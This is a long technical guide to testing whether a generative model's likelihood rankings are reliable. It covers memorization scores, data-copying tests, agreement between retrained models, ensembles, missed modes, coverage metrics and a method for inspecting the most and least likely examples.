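With the low learning rate on MNIST, the training and test losses showed no visible gap. Yet one image had a log-likelihood of −178 nats when it was left out of the training data and −97 when it was included. The lower value makes it a far outlier, but the higher one is about average for images of the same digit, so someone who sorted the training images by likelihood to find badly written digits would miss it.

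With the high learning rate, a gap did appear, but the most memorized digits already had high scores before then, so stopping training as soon as the gap opened would not have prevented the memorization.

Such cases were common in the CelebA results. Van den Burg and Williams classed the 5% of faces with the highest memorization scores, about 8,100 of 162,770, as highly memorized. More than half of these had log-likelihoods within the central 90% of the whole collection. Faces with low likelihoods were memorized more often than others, but inspecting only those faces would miss most of the memorized ones. Some highly memorized images looked odd, while others looked much like images with low memorization scores.

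Memorization can reorder training examples only if their memorization scores differ, and on CIFAR-10 the scores differ by hundreds of nats. There is no general threshold for a worrying score. Van den Burg and Williams advise against comparing scores between datasets, and they found that typical scores can differ even between classes in the same dataset. For ranking, it makes sense to judge the scores against the gap in log-likelihood between the examples you need to order.

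Differentially private training limits the scores by restricting how much any single example can affect the result. With privacy parameter ε, no leave-one-out memorization score can exceed ε nats. But low measured scores don't prove that the training was private.

The main experiments took about 200 hours on a desktop computer with one consumer graphics card. A hundred training runs would take far too much compute for a large model, but you can restrict the check to a few hundred examples near the cut-off that matters. If each of 10 runs leaves out a random half of these examples, each example gets about five scores from models trained on it and about five from models that weren't. The rest of the training data stays the same, so the model hardly changes.

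### Cheaper tests on generated samples

A common quick check for memorization is to generate samples and find the nearest training example to each one. Theis and colleagues showed that this easily fails with ordinary pixel distances. They cut a window of 28 by 28 pixels from each CIFAR-10 training image, moved the window diagonally by one to four pixels, and searched for the closest original window. A barely visible shift of two pixels was enough to change the nearest neighbour, so a model that stored slightly shifted training images would pass the test.

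Distance measures that better reflect human perception help detect shifted copies of training images. However, no distance measure would reveal overfitting in a model that produces nothing close to a training image, for instance one that generates only a small fraction of all plausible images.

Recent work often counts a generated image as a copy if it is much closer to one training image than to any other. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) requires the squared distance to the nearest training image to be at most a fixed fraction of the squared distance to the second nearest. This adjusts for regions where all the images are similar. But if the training set contains the same image twice, a copy of it is equally close to both, so the test misses it. Removing duplicates first, or using the average distance to several neighbours, reduces the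 problem.

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) measures the distance from each generated and each held-out example to the nearest training example. If the model matches the true distribution, a random generated example is farther from the training set than a random held-out example half of the time. If this happens much less than half of the time, it indicates copying.

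This share is calculated like an AUC, by counting pairs. With m generated and n held-out examples, let U be the number of pairs in which the generated example is farther away. The test statistic is

Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

For example, with 1,000 examples of each kind and a share of 45%, Z is −3.9, which chance would very rarely produce.

Copying in one region and a poor fit in another can cancel out in an overall test, so Meehan and colleagues also divide the data into clusters and test each one. For a variational autoencoder trained on MNIST, Z was −8.54 in one cluster, which indicates copying, and +3.30 in another, where the generated digits were too far from the training data. The method needs a meaningful measure of distance between examples and enough held-out data. For an ImageNet model, they had only 50 test images per category, so they could use just three clusters.

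Other tests give only a single number for the whole model. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2021) describes a dog-picture generation contest whose organizers penalized entries if their pictures were, on average, too similar to the training photographs. This average can reveal widespread copying but not a few memorized examples.

Sample-based tests also measure something different from the memorization score. Van den Burg and Williams compared each training face's distance to the nearest generated image with its distance to the nearest held-out image, and found that this comparison did not correlate strongly with the face's memorization score. Training on an example may make it much more likely under the model, yet the model may still almost never generate it. Even after the memorized MNIST digit's log-likelihood rose to −97 nats, the model would generate an exact copy only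 about once in 10^42 samples. Sample-based tests are useful for finding copied outputs, but for checking a ranking they cannot replace comparing an example's scores with and without it in the training data.

### Diffusion and language models

A diffusion model's held-out loss can keep improving while the model starts to copy its training images. Sule and colleagues trained models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet photographs, and the validation loss fell throughout training for every model. By about a million steps, every model except the one trained on 4,096 photographs generated only copies. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* had reported a test loss that eventually rises, so a rising loss is a warning sign, but a loss that keeps falling doesn't rule out memorization.

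Sule and colleagues looked for a warning sign that requires neither retraining nor generated samples. They measured the curvature of the loss, meaning how much its slope changes with a small change to the input image. In a model trained on 128 faces, the average curvature for training and validation images began to diverge when copying accelerated. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training. But the curvature at an individual training image did not predict how often the model copied that image, so a developer can't use it to identify which ranks to distrust.

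They also prove a bound on the memorization of individual images, but computing it still requires retraining, because it depends on the distance to the nearest neighbour and the curvature in a model trained without the image. Comparing the diffusion losses of models trained with and without an image is not quite the same as comparing their log-likelihoods, because the loss only bounds the log-likelihood, and the gap can differ between the two models.

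A language model may give a text high probability because it is predictable rather than memorized. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) therefore divides the probability of a continuation after an opening by its probability without that opening. A stock phrase is likely either way and gets a low ratio. In tests on OPT and Llama models, passages with low ratios tended to be natural English. High ratios were typical of web addresses, heavy formatting, niche topics and boilerplate that appears word for word on many websites. The ratio can also be high without memorization, for example if the opening is the first half of a multiplication table and the continuation is the rest.

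How often a language model copies its training data depends heavily on the prompt. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) counted how often a model called Comma reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens of its training data. This happened in 10.7% of texts generated without a prompt and in 0.8% of those generated from generic prompts. Some of these matches may not interest an auditor, since 29% of the unprompted texts resembled code. The study therefore repeats its analysis with only natural-language texts and with only passages whose first 50 tokens occur fewer than 10 times in the training data.

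*LogitTrace* (2025) notes that outsiders usually can't find out whether a particular text was in a model's training data, so it relies partly on experiments that add known texts to that data. A developer can measure memorization in a similar way by writing 200 similar texts, adding a random 100 to the training data, and comparing the two groups' average log-likelihoods after training. This needs only one training run. The difference estimates the memorization score for texts of that kind, but doesn't give a score for each text.

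### Two models trained on separate halves

A ranking can depend on the training sample even if the model has memorized nothing. To test this, you can train two models on separate halves of the data and compare the scores they give to the same inputs.

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, trace the test to a 2024 experiment by Kadkhodaie, Guth, Simoncelli and Mallat, who trained two diffusion models on separate sets of celebrity photographs and had both generate images from the same random noise. When the training sets were small, each model reproduced photographs from its own set. When the sets were large, the two models produced almost identical new images.

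Guth and colleagues compared their two models' log-probabilities instead, which tests the ranking directly. The models nearly agreed once each had 100,000 training images. They reached agreement on the most probable images last, so the top of the ranking is least reliable when there is less data.

Comparing the two models also tests for memorization, because both scored the training images from both halves. Each image was in only one model's training data, so the difference between its two scores is a rough measure of memorization, based on a single pair of runs. If the models had memorized many of their own 100,000 images, the scores would not have agreed so well. Scoring images that neither model was trained on would measure instability without memorization.

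Training two models on the full data with different random seeds would be a weaker test, because both would be affected by the quirks of the same sample. However, training on halves somewhat exaggerates the instability of the final model, which has twice as much data. If you have already run the cross-validation for memorization scores, you don't need extra models. Every example has 10 scores from models that did not train on it, and the spread of these scores shows how stable they are.

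### How much agreement is enough?

A high correlation between two models' scores can still leave many pairs in a different order. If the scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the share of pairs that the two models order differently is

arccos(r)/π.

To see why, take two random examples and subtract one's score from the other's in each model. These two differences also have correlation r. You can picture them as the positions of a random point, drawn from a round two-dimensional bell curve, along two axes that meet at an angle of arccos(r). The models rank the two examples in opposite orders when these positions have opposite signs. That happens in two wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), which together cover arccos(r)/π of the full circle.

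| Correlation | Pairs ordered differently | Pairs each model gets wrong if errors are independent | Overlap of the two lowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14% | 10% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 10% | 7% | 67% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 3.2% | 85% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 95% |

The third column assumes that each model's score is the true log-density plus an independent error of the same typical size. Without that assumption, the disagreement rate gives only a minimum error rate. When two models order a pair differently, one of them must be wrong, so if they disagree on 10% of pairs, they get at least 5% wrong on average. They could also both be wrong about any number of the pairs they agree on.

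The last column matters most if you act on the extremes. At a correlation of 0.95, a third of the payments in one model's lowest 1% would be missing from the other's. Real log-likelihoods are often skewed, so it is better to count the disagreements and the overlap directly. A thousand examples give 499,500 pairs to compare.

The count should cover the examples you need to rank against each other. The log-probabilities of Guth and colleagues' photographs have a standard deviation of roughly 3,800 nats. If the remaining disagreement of about 94 nats between their two models is the standard deviation of the difference between the models' log-probabilities, the models order only about 0.8% of random pairs differently. But if two photographs are only 50 nats apart on average across retrained models, two such models would disagree about their order 42% of the time.

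### Ensembles that penalize disagreement

Instead of only measuring disagreement, you can build it into the score. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, train several models and rank an input by

average of log q(x) − variance of log q(x),

where the average and variance are taken over the models. The formula comes from the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a correction for the gap between training and test performance. Suppose image A has an average log-likelihood of −7,000 nats with a standard deviation of 10, and image B has −7,050 with a standard deviation of 5. WAIC is −7,100 for A and −7,075 for B, so B ranks higher.

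The variance is in squared nats, so the balance between the two terms depends on the units. If you divided the log-likelihoods by 3,072 to get a value per dimension, the penalty would almost vanish and A would rank higher again. The formula is meant for total log-likelihoods in nats.

Choi and colleagues used five models with different initial weights, all trained on the full training set. They measured how well the scores separated normal from foreign inputs, with these AUCs:

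| Training data | Foreign inputs | One model | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.075 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Upside-down CIFAR-10 images | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Normal card payments | Fraudulent payments | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The house-number result surprised Choi and colleagues. They had expected WAIC to fail because, for an ensemble of fitted bell curves, both WAIC and the density are highest at the centre. If house numbers lay in a region where the models had accurately estimated a high density, the models should have agreed about them. Choi and colleagues suggest that the likelihoods of images so different from the training data are very sensitive to the model's initial weights and settings.

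This is evidence that house numbers rank high at least partly because of estimation error. It isn't conclusive, because the models gave house numbers different likelihoods but still tended to rank them above the training source. The improvement on house numbers may also not carry over to other uses, since for card payments the ensemble did almost no better than a single model.

### Errors that all the models share

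Agreement between retrained models shows that the scores don't depend much on the training sample or random seed, so their variance is low, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. Guth and colleagues consider a large bias unlikely because their model's held-out score is close to the best published ones. But differences in method alone can shift held-out scores by thousands of nats per image, so this comparison could miss a bias large enough to reorder many images.

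The upside-down photographs in the table are a likely example of shared bias. Few real photographs are upside down, so turning one over should usually lower its density. But a single model scored the turned images about the same as the originals, and the ensemble separated them no better. A detector based on an image classifier reached an AUC of 0.842 on the same task, so the images do contain information that distinguishes the two groups.

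Maillard and Goldt showed mathematically that models trained on separate data can agree before they learn the main directions in which the data vary. Their data follow a bell curve in many dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where it is larger. If that variance is 1.5, a model needs more than four training examples per dimension to begin to detect the special direction. Just below that number, two models trained on separate data turn the same noise into very similar outputs, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, although neither has found the direction. They also saw agreement come before learning the main directions in networks trained on images.

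This omission would do little harm to a density ranking, because an example two standard deviations out along the missed direction loses only about 1 nat relative to one at the centre. Maillard and Goldt mention a more serious case, in which the data have several clusters and both models learn the same subset of them. The models' outputs can then agree closely even though the KL divergence from the true distribution is large. Drawing new random halves would probably not expose the problem, because each half contains about the same share of the missing clusters.

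## Checking for kinds of example the model has missed

A mode is a cluster or kind of example in the data, such as drawings in a collection of photographs. Retraining won't expose a mode that every retrained model underrates. Suppose one in a thousand of a bank's payments settles a dead customer's estate, and the model underrates these payments by 100 nats, which puts them below everything else. In a month with a million payments, the thousand that the model rates least likely are all estate settlements, so an analyst who reads only those finds no fraud.

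Even an exact model assigns lower density to examples from a rarer mode. If a mode makes up a share w of the data, its examples have log-densities lower by log(1/w) than they would if the data contained only that mode. For a mode that makes up one payment in a thousand, the reduction is 6.9 nats. The 100 nats of error are in addition to this reduction.

### Too little density or too few samples

Developers often check a model's samples for missing modes. But the model can rank a mode's real examples correctly even if it rarely generates that mode, or underrate them even if it generates the mode often.

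| Situation | Scores of the mode's real examples | The mode in generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives the mode almost no probability | Far too low | Almost never appears |
| The model gives the mode the right total probability but spreads it over too large a volume | Too low | Appears often enough, but distorted |
| The model is a mixture of 1% good model and 99% white noise | 4.61 nats too low, like all other real examples | Appears 100 times too seldom |
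| The sampler excludes unlikely tokens | Correct | Appears too seldom |

The ranking is wrong only in the top two rows. In high dimensions, spreading a mode too widely can greatly lower the density the model gives its real examples. If a bell-shaped mode has 3,072 dimensions and the model makes it 20% too wide in each, its real examples lose 91 nats of log-density on average, even though the mode appears in the samples at the right rate.

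Sampling from the model also can't show how badly it underrates a mode. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that n samples cannot distinguish between probabilities far below 1/n. If a mode makes up 0.1% of the data and the model underrates every example in it by 5 nats, the mode will appear about seven times in a million samples. In 10,000 samples you would probably see none, whether the error is 5 nats or 500. Scoring real examples of the mode measures the error much more finely.

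Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, show that a kind of example can be rare in a model's samples even though the model can generate it. They used the internal features of an image classifier to identify sparse regions. Ordinary sampling rarely produced images from these regions, but the samples had nearly the same spread of densities as real images, which are also rare there. Steering the sampler towards sparse regions produced new, realistic images that did not copy the training data. This doesn't prove that the model scored such images correctly, and its likelihood estimates disagreed with several other measures of density and with human judgment.

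### Why the average hides a missed mode

If a kind of example makes up a fraction w of the data and the model underrates it by L nats, the average log-likelihood falls by about w × L. For example, if the model underrates 0.1% of the data by 100 nats, the average falls by 0.1 nats per example, or 0.00005 bits per dimension for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. With 10,000 test images whose scores have a standard deviation of 1,240 nats, the standard error of the average is 12.4 nats, more than a hundred times that drop.

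Missing a rare kind of example adds little to the average loss, so training does little to prevent it. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained language models on film reviews with different amounts of weight decay, a setting that pushes a model's weights towards zero. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the average loss from 0.051 to 0.068. When the average counted every distinct token equally, however common it was, the loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. These are losses on the training text, which the models had nearly memorized, so the effect on new text may differ.

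*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compares compressed language models on held-out perplexity and on rare words. Two models had perplexities of 24.8 and 25.0, but one could define 60.4% of the rare words and the other only 29.1%. This is indirect evidence about how the models rank examples, because defining a word is a different task from giving it the right probability. Per-token perplexities also aren't strictly comparable between models that split words differently.

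### How large a test set has to be

The test set may not contain any examples from the mode the model has missed. The chance that n random examples include none from a mode with weight w is (1 − w)^n, or roughly e^(−wn). For w = 0.001, this is 37% with 1,000 examples and about 0.005% with 10,000.

If you check n random examples and find none of a certain kind, the weight of that kind is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. With 10,000 examples, the limit is 0.03%. The rule holds only if you can recognize that kind and decided to look for it before checking.

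The Good–Turing estimate gives the total probability of the kinds missing from a sample, even if nobody has thought of them. It equals the share of examples in the sample whose kind occurs exactly once. If you sort 10,000 payments by type of merchant and 40 types occur once, about 0.4% of future payments will come from types missing from the sample. LeBrun and colleagues applied the estimate to web text and found that, even after more than 10 million sequences of three or more words, the next sequence still had a considerable chance of being new.

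A few examples of a rare group aren't enough to measure its average score accurately. If scores within the group have a standard deviation of 1,240 nats, you need about 590 examples to estimate the average to within 100 nats. A random test set would need about 590,000 images to contain that many from a group that makes up 0.1% of the data. It is usually easier to collect examples of the rare group deliberately and report their average score separately. If you also want an overall average, you have to weight the group down to its natural share.

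The test set should also stay the same when the training data change. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of adapting language models to Québec French, reports that removing literary text with a rich vocabulary from the training corpus improved perplexity because the remaining text was easier to predict. A model could therefore get a better perplexity while failing to learn the dialect.

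### Objectives that cover modes and objectives that drop them

A model fitted by maximum likelihood tends to cover every mode but also to put extra density between them. For example, the data might come from two equally common clusters on a line, both bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −5 and 5. The best single bell curve by maximum likelihood is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 5.1. Its density is 0.078 at the midpoint and 0.048 at the cluster centres, where the true densities are about 0.0000015 and 0.20. The model covers both clusters, but it ranks the nearly empty midpoint above both cluster centres.

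Theis and colleagues also fitted a single bell curve to clustered data using other objectives, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which generative adversarial networks approximately minimize, and maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar samples are within and between the two distributions. With both of these, the fitted curve covered one cluster and missed other parts of the data. In the example with clusters at −5 and 5, a curve that fits only the right-hand cluster gives examples in the left-hand cluster log-densities that are 49 nats too low on average.

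The reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), also allows a model to drop modes. It averages log q(x) − log p(x) over the model's own distribution, so real examples that the model never generates don't enter the average. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on training fast video generators to imitate slower ones, proves that when modes don't overlap, a model that fits one mode of weight π perfectly and drops the rest has a reverse KL divergence of −log π. If the kept mode holds 99.9% of the data, the reverse KL divergence is about 0.001 nats, while the ordinary KL divergence is infinite.

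*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) illustrates that when the target distribution has two modes, the reverse KL divergence can have a separate local minimum at each. The mode the model learns may then depend on where training starts, so retraining with other random seeds can sometimes reveal a mode it missed.

This matters for language models because developers usually train them in several stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning erases less of what a model knew than fine-tuning on example texts does. Fine-tuning can pull probability away from old modes as it stretches the model to cover new examples, while reinforcement learning can shift one mode and leave the others alone. One might expect the opposite because, according to the book, fine-tuning minimizes the ordinary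 KL divergence and the usual form of reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse one. You can't tell from the objective alone which modes are missing, so it is best to test the exact version of the model that will do the ranking.

In *MixCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained language models to minimize a mixture of ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, and got better generated text than with maximum likelihood alone. Such a mixture may lower the density a model assigns to garbled text, but it also puts less weight on covering rare modes, so a developer who uses it for ranking should check both.

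### Held-out scores by group

The most direct check is to compute the held-out score separately for each class, source or subgroup. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) do this for language models in *Paloma*, using 546 kinds of English text and code, such as individual Reddit forums and programming languages. They take samples of similar size from each kind and aim for at least 100,000 tokens, because measured perplexity varies more with smaller samples.

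A large gap in perplexity needs investigation before anyone blames the model. In experiments by Magnusson and colleagues, one model had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from one collection and 14 on an overlapping set of academic papers from another, a difference of about 10 nats per token. They warn that such sets can differ because the people who compiled them processed the text differently. They also found unusual gaps on many kinds of text in models trained only on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages.

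A model may give a group of examples low scores because it underrates them, or because they really are rarer or harder to predict. *Classist Tools* (2024) found that language models gave higher perplexity to the speech of characters from lower social classes in British and American shows, so a filter that drops unlikely text would remove more of this speech. The perplexities alone aren't enough to tell whether the models underrate it.

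You can separate these explanations by training a second model on the group alone. Call its density s(x), the main model's density q(x), and the group's share of the data w. Then

average underrating of the group ≥ log w + average over the group of [log s(x) − log q(x)].

This holds because the true density is at least w times the group's own density, and no model can give the group's examples a higher average log-density than the group's own density does. Suppose the main model gives held-out drawings an average of −7,100 nats, a model trained only on drawings gives them −6,990, and w is 0.001. The main model then underrates drawings by at least 110 − 6.9 = 103 nats on average, apart from sampling error. Since both models score the same images, much of the variation between images cancels in the difference between their scores, and far fewer than 590 examples may be enough. But a specialist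 model trained on too little data will score poorly, so a small or negative result does not show that the main model rates the group correctly.

Imbalanced training data can also raise the scores of whole groups. *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness* describes earlier findings that protein models give systematically higher likelihoods to proteins from some species than to their counterparts from others. Researchers traced this to the mix of species in the training data. Someone choosing proteins by likelihood could avoid part of the problem by comparing candidates only within the same species.

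If the data have no labels, you can cluster them using features from a separate network and score each cluster. This misses any mode that is absent from the test set or that the features don't distinguish from a common one. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With 546 groups and a 5% significance level, about 27 would look unusual by chance.

### Telling data from samples

You can also search for missed modes without naming them, by training a classifier to distinguish held-out data from the model's samples. With equal numbers of both, the ideal classifier gives an input x a probability c(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) of being real. It follows that

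log [c(x)/(1 − c(x))] = log p(x) − log q(x),

which is exactly how much the model underrates x. The real examples with the highest values are candidates for a missed mode. It makes sense to compare them with the median instead of with zero, since a mixture of 1% good model and 99% noise would give every real photograph a harmless value of 4.61.

A classifier trained to tell real images from model samples only approximates the ratio of their densities. It should score images it didn't train on, but 10,000 real images include only about ten from a mode that makes up 0.1% of the data. It also can't measure very large errors, because without samples near a missed mode it can't learn whether the model's log density there is too low by 20 nats or 200. And if the real images have integer pixel values while the samples have fractional ones, the classifier can separate them perfectly without learning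 anything about modes.

When the data have class labels and the model can generate examples of a requested class, you can train an ordinary classifier on generated examples and test it on real ones. Borji describes an experiment in which an image classifier trained this way was 27.9% less accurate than one trained on real images. The classes with the largest losses showed where the generator had failed. This tests the model's samples and doesn't measure its likelihoods, so if accuracy is low in a class, you still need to examine the likelihoods of examples in that class.

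### Coverage and recall

Several measures estimate how much of the real data a model's samples cover, usually by comparing images using features from a trained network. To compute recall, you draw a ball around each generated sample, reaching to its k-th nearest generated neighbour, and calculate the share of real examples inside at least one ball. For coverage, you draw the balls around real examples instead and calculate the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample.

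These measures can miss obvious differences. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) constructed two different sets of five points, each arranged as a pentagon, that get perfect recall and coverage. They also tested recall using 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 real photographs in place of generated ones. Recall was 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50, although the larger sets represent the data better. They attribute this to oversized balls. The balls also shrink as the samples become denser, which offsets the benefit of having more samples. *CADMA* (2026) also warns that geometric measures like these can give high recall to models that cover the data poorly.

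Vashist and colleagues propose measuring the distance from each real example to the nearest generated one. In the same test, the average distance fell from 10.57 to 9.56. This helps check a ranking because you can list the real examples with the largest distances and see whether they belong to one kind.

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six measures of diversity on artificial data. In one test, the real data had ten modes and the generator lost nine of them, either one by one or by gradually reducing the weight of all nine together. Coverage and probabilistic recall responded correctly in both cases. Ordinary recall failed when the nine modes faded together, perhaps because the balls around a few scattered samples are large enough to cover a whole mode.

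All six measures failed when the generator replaced two modes with one wide component, the same error maximum likelihood makes when it fits a single bell curve to two modes. Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes new versions and runs them on the same tests. Seven of its results for the older measures differed from the original ones, so a single pass or fail may depend on the random seed.

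None of these averages can detect the loss of a very rare mode. Losing a mode with a weight of 0.1% lowers coverage by at most 0.001, while the standard error with 10,000 real examples is about 0.003 when coverage is 0.9. You would have to compute coverage within the rare group, and even that would describe the model's samples rather than the densities it assigns.

### Planting a rare group

If you can retrain the model, you can control how rare a group is. For example, if you have plenty of drawings, you can train one model with drawings as 1% of the data and another with 0.01%. If no other data resemble drawings and both models match their training distributions exactly, the second model's average log-likelihood for new drawings will be lower by log 100 = 4.6 nats. Any further drop shows how much more the second model underrates drawings than the first does. Repeating this with several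 proportions of drawings shows roughly how rare a group can be before the model starts to miss it. The result applies to groups about as hard to learn as drawings, and it doesn't identify which real groups the model has missed.

LeBrun and colleagues go further by using an artificial language in which every sentence has a known probability. Around the fifth pass through the million training sentences, a GPT-2 model's errors in estimating the probabilities of those sentences were close to zero, for rare and common sentences alike, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences. Testing the model on rare training sentences would therefore have missed this problem.

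LeBrun and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on 30 million sentences. Its perplexity on new sentences fell from 25.4 to 21.6, but the underrating levelled off without disappearing. They found the same pattern when they started from pretrained models. Sentence length explained only part of the underrating, since the errors on long sentences were larger than the sum of typical per-token errors. The overrating of garbled sentences emerged gradually as they made more random edits to each test sentence, up to 30.

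Cao and colleagues have since offered a reason why more data helps so slowly. They analyse a simplified model that draws each word independently, with word frequencies that follow a power law with exponent α. The chance of generating a rare word that disrupts the rest of the text shrinks in proportion to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the amount of training data. Reducing this chance tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data if α is 1.5, and 100 billion times as much if α is 1.1, which is closer to real text. A larger collection always contains new words that occur only once. Cao and colleagues expect the same of rare concepts. This is an extrapolation from the simplified model, and it concerns generated text, not the scores of human sentences.

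Rare sentences can also rank below garbled ones without any error in the model. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) examined 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the two have nearly the same meaning. They had predicted this because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely people are to express its message. A correct sentence about an unusual event may really be less probable than a common sentence with a typing error.

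## Looking at the most and least likely examples

Sorting examples by log-likelihood and looking at both ends of the list often reveals which property of the input determines the order. It can also turn up broken files, wrong labels and duplicates. This takes an afternoon at most, but it needs some precautions because people readily see patterns in any sorted list.

### Setting up the inspection

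Held-out data, training data and the model's own samples belong in three separate lists. In a combined list, memorized training examples would move up, and a strange picture near the top could be either an odd photograph or a fault of the model. For each list:

1. Write down beforehand what should appear at each end if the ranking suits its purpose.
2. Take the 50 most likely examples, the 50 least likely, and 50 random ones from the middle half.
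3. Add controls. For images, these could be a uniform grey picture and pure noise. For text, they could be an empty string, random characters and one sentence repeated many times.
4. Shuffle everything and give it to somebody who cannot see the scores.

The random examples provide a baseline. If 60% of the most likely photographs show outdoor scenes, that means little when 60% of the middle ones do too. The controls reveal serious mistakes, such as a reversed sign, which would usually put noise near the top of the ranking.

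If a viewer compares the groups on 20 unrelated properties, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ at the 5% level by luck alone, so it is safer to look for patterns in one half of the held-out data and test them on the other half. To test a pattern, you can mix 50 top examples with 50 middle ones and ask the viewer to assign each to a group using only the suspected property. Someone who guesses will get 50 right on average, and 60 or more only about 3% of the time.

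Near-duplicates can crowd other examples out of the top of a ranking. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) describes a search for memorized text in 200,000 samples from GPT-2, sorted by perplexity. Several hundred of the samples were copies of the same website's user guidelines. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and looked further down the list. They inspected 100 of the top 1,000 texts, chosen so that a share √(k/1,000) of them came from the top k, which put about 32 in the top 100. With a deterministic score, exact duplicates are easy to find because they have the same log-likelihood and end up next to each other.

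### Measuring what the eye suggests

Once the viewer suspects that a property affects the ranking, a program can measure it on every example. Useful measures include compressed file size, contrast, text length and the share of repeated phrases. The rank correlation between the property and log-likelihood then shows how closely the property follows the ranking across all examples.

This step is necessary because the most and least likely examples are a poor guide to how the model ranks the rest. If a damaged disk has blanked 50 of 50,000 photographs, the blank ones may fill the top 50 without affecting the order of the other 49,950. Even a property that correlates strongly with log-likelihood leaves much of the order unexplained. If log-likelihoods have a standard deviation of 3,800 nats and a correlation of −0.9 with file size, their standard deviation among images of the same file size is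 still about 1,660 nats.

Correlations also depend on which examples you include. The 97% correlation between log-density and information content in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* comes from 1,344 images of faces, 192 at each of seven levels of blur, from none to extreme. (Information content is PNG file size in the text, but a figure caption refers to JPEG.) Blur shrinks the file and raises the density, so it creates a correlation by itself. If the levels of blur differed by about 5.7 times as much as the images within a level, the overall correlation could reach 97% even if file size and density were unrelated within every level. The correlation for the unblurred images alone would be more informative.

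Changing a property directly gives clearer evidence of its effect. In the same experiment, blurring a face always raised its likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

### What comes first and last among photographs

When Guth and colleagues ranked ImageNet photographs by likelihood, small objects on blank backgrounds came first and dense textures came last. The controls followed the same pattern, with a uniform grey image scoring about 9,900 nats above the most likely example photograph and pure noise scoring about 3,700 nats below the least likely one.

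To separate contrast from brightness, they multiplied an image's pixel values by one number and added another, which leaves its content the same. Brightness had hardly any effect on the score, but higher contrast lowered it. They also measured sparsity, meaning how few details an image consists of. A wavelet transform describes an image by d coefficients, each for detail of a certain size at a certain place. The participation ratio of these coefficients is

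(sum of absolute values)² / (d × sum of squares).

If a tenth of the coefficients are equally large and the rest are zero, the ratio is 0.1. Images with lower ratios tended to have higher log-probabilities, and this simple measure accounted for a significant portion of the variation.

A viewer might take this for a fault, since nobody asked for a ranking by simplicity. But simple images may really have a higher density. Guth and colleagues consider a kind of image that makes up a share f of the data and fills a region of width r in each of d dimensions. Its log-density is

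log f − d · log r.

Halving the contrast of every image of that kind halves r. With 4,096 pixels, this raises the log-density by 4,096 × log 2 = 2,839 nats. Making the kind a hundred times rarer lowers the log-density by only 4.6 nats. Low-contrast images can therefore have a very high true density even if the source seldom produces them, and the images at the bottom of the list need not belong to rare kinds.

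For a normalized model, the bound on overrating is further evidence that the top images belong near the top. The chance that the model overrates even one of 50,000 held-out photographs by 20 nats or more is at most about 1 in 10,000, so the true log densities of the top photographs are almost certainly no more than 20 nats below the model's values. Photographs that the model underrates may deserve an even higher rank. Guth and colleagues' model is only approximately normalized, so any error in its normalizing constant would add to the 20 nats.

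A high true density doesn't make an image ordinary. Sehwag and colleagues scored several image collections with DenseFlow, a normalizing flow, on a scale where lower values mean higher likelihood. Real ImageNet photographs averaged 3.4, artistic renditions of objects 2.5, and sketches 1.2, so sketches were the most likely of the three even though they are rare in the training data. Someone who had written down a prediction that sketches would rank as least likely would have learned that this ranking is unsuitable for finding unusual kinds of picture.

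Isolated outliers are worth inspecting one by one. When Guth and colleagues trained a model on greyscale celebrity faces, some of the least likely test images turned out to be corrupted. On CIFAR-10, the outliers were instead among the most likely images, and they were greyscale photographs in a colour dataset. Their three colour channels are identical, so they fill only a tiny part of the space of colour images. Mislabelled examples may not stand out in the full ranking, but you can find them by ranking each class separately with a model of that class and checking the least likely examples.

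### Searching for the highest score

Ranking existing photographs is different from searching all possible images for the one with the highest score. A search tends to find the images that the model overrates most, and the bound on overrating does not apply to images found this way.

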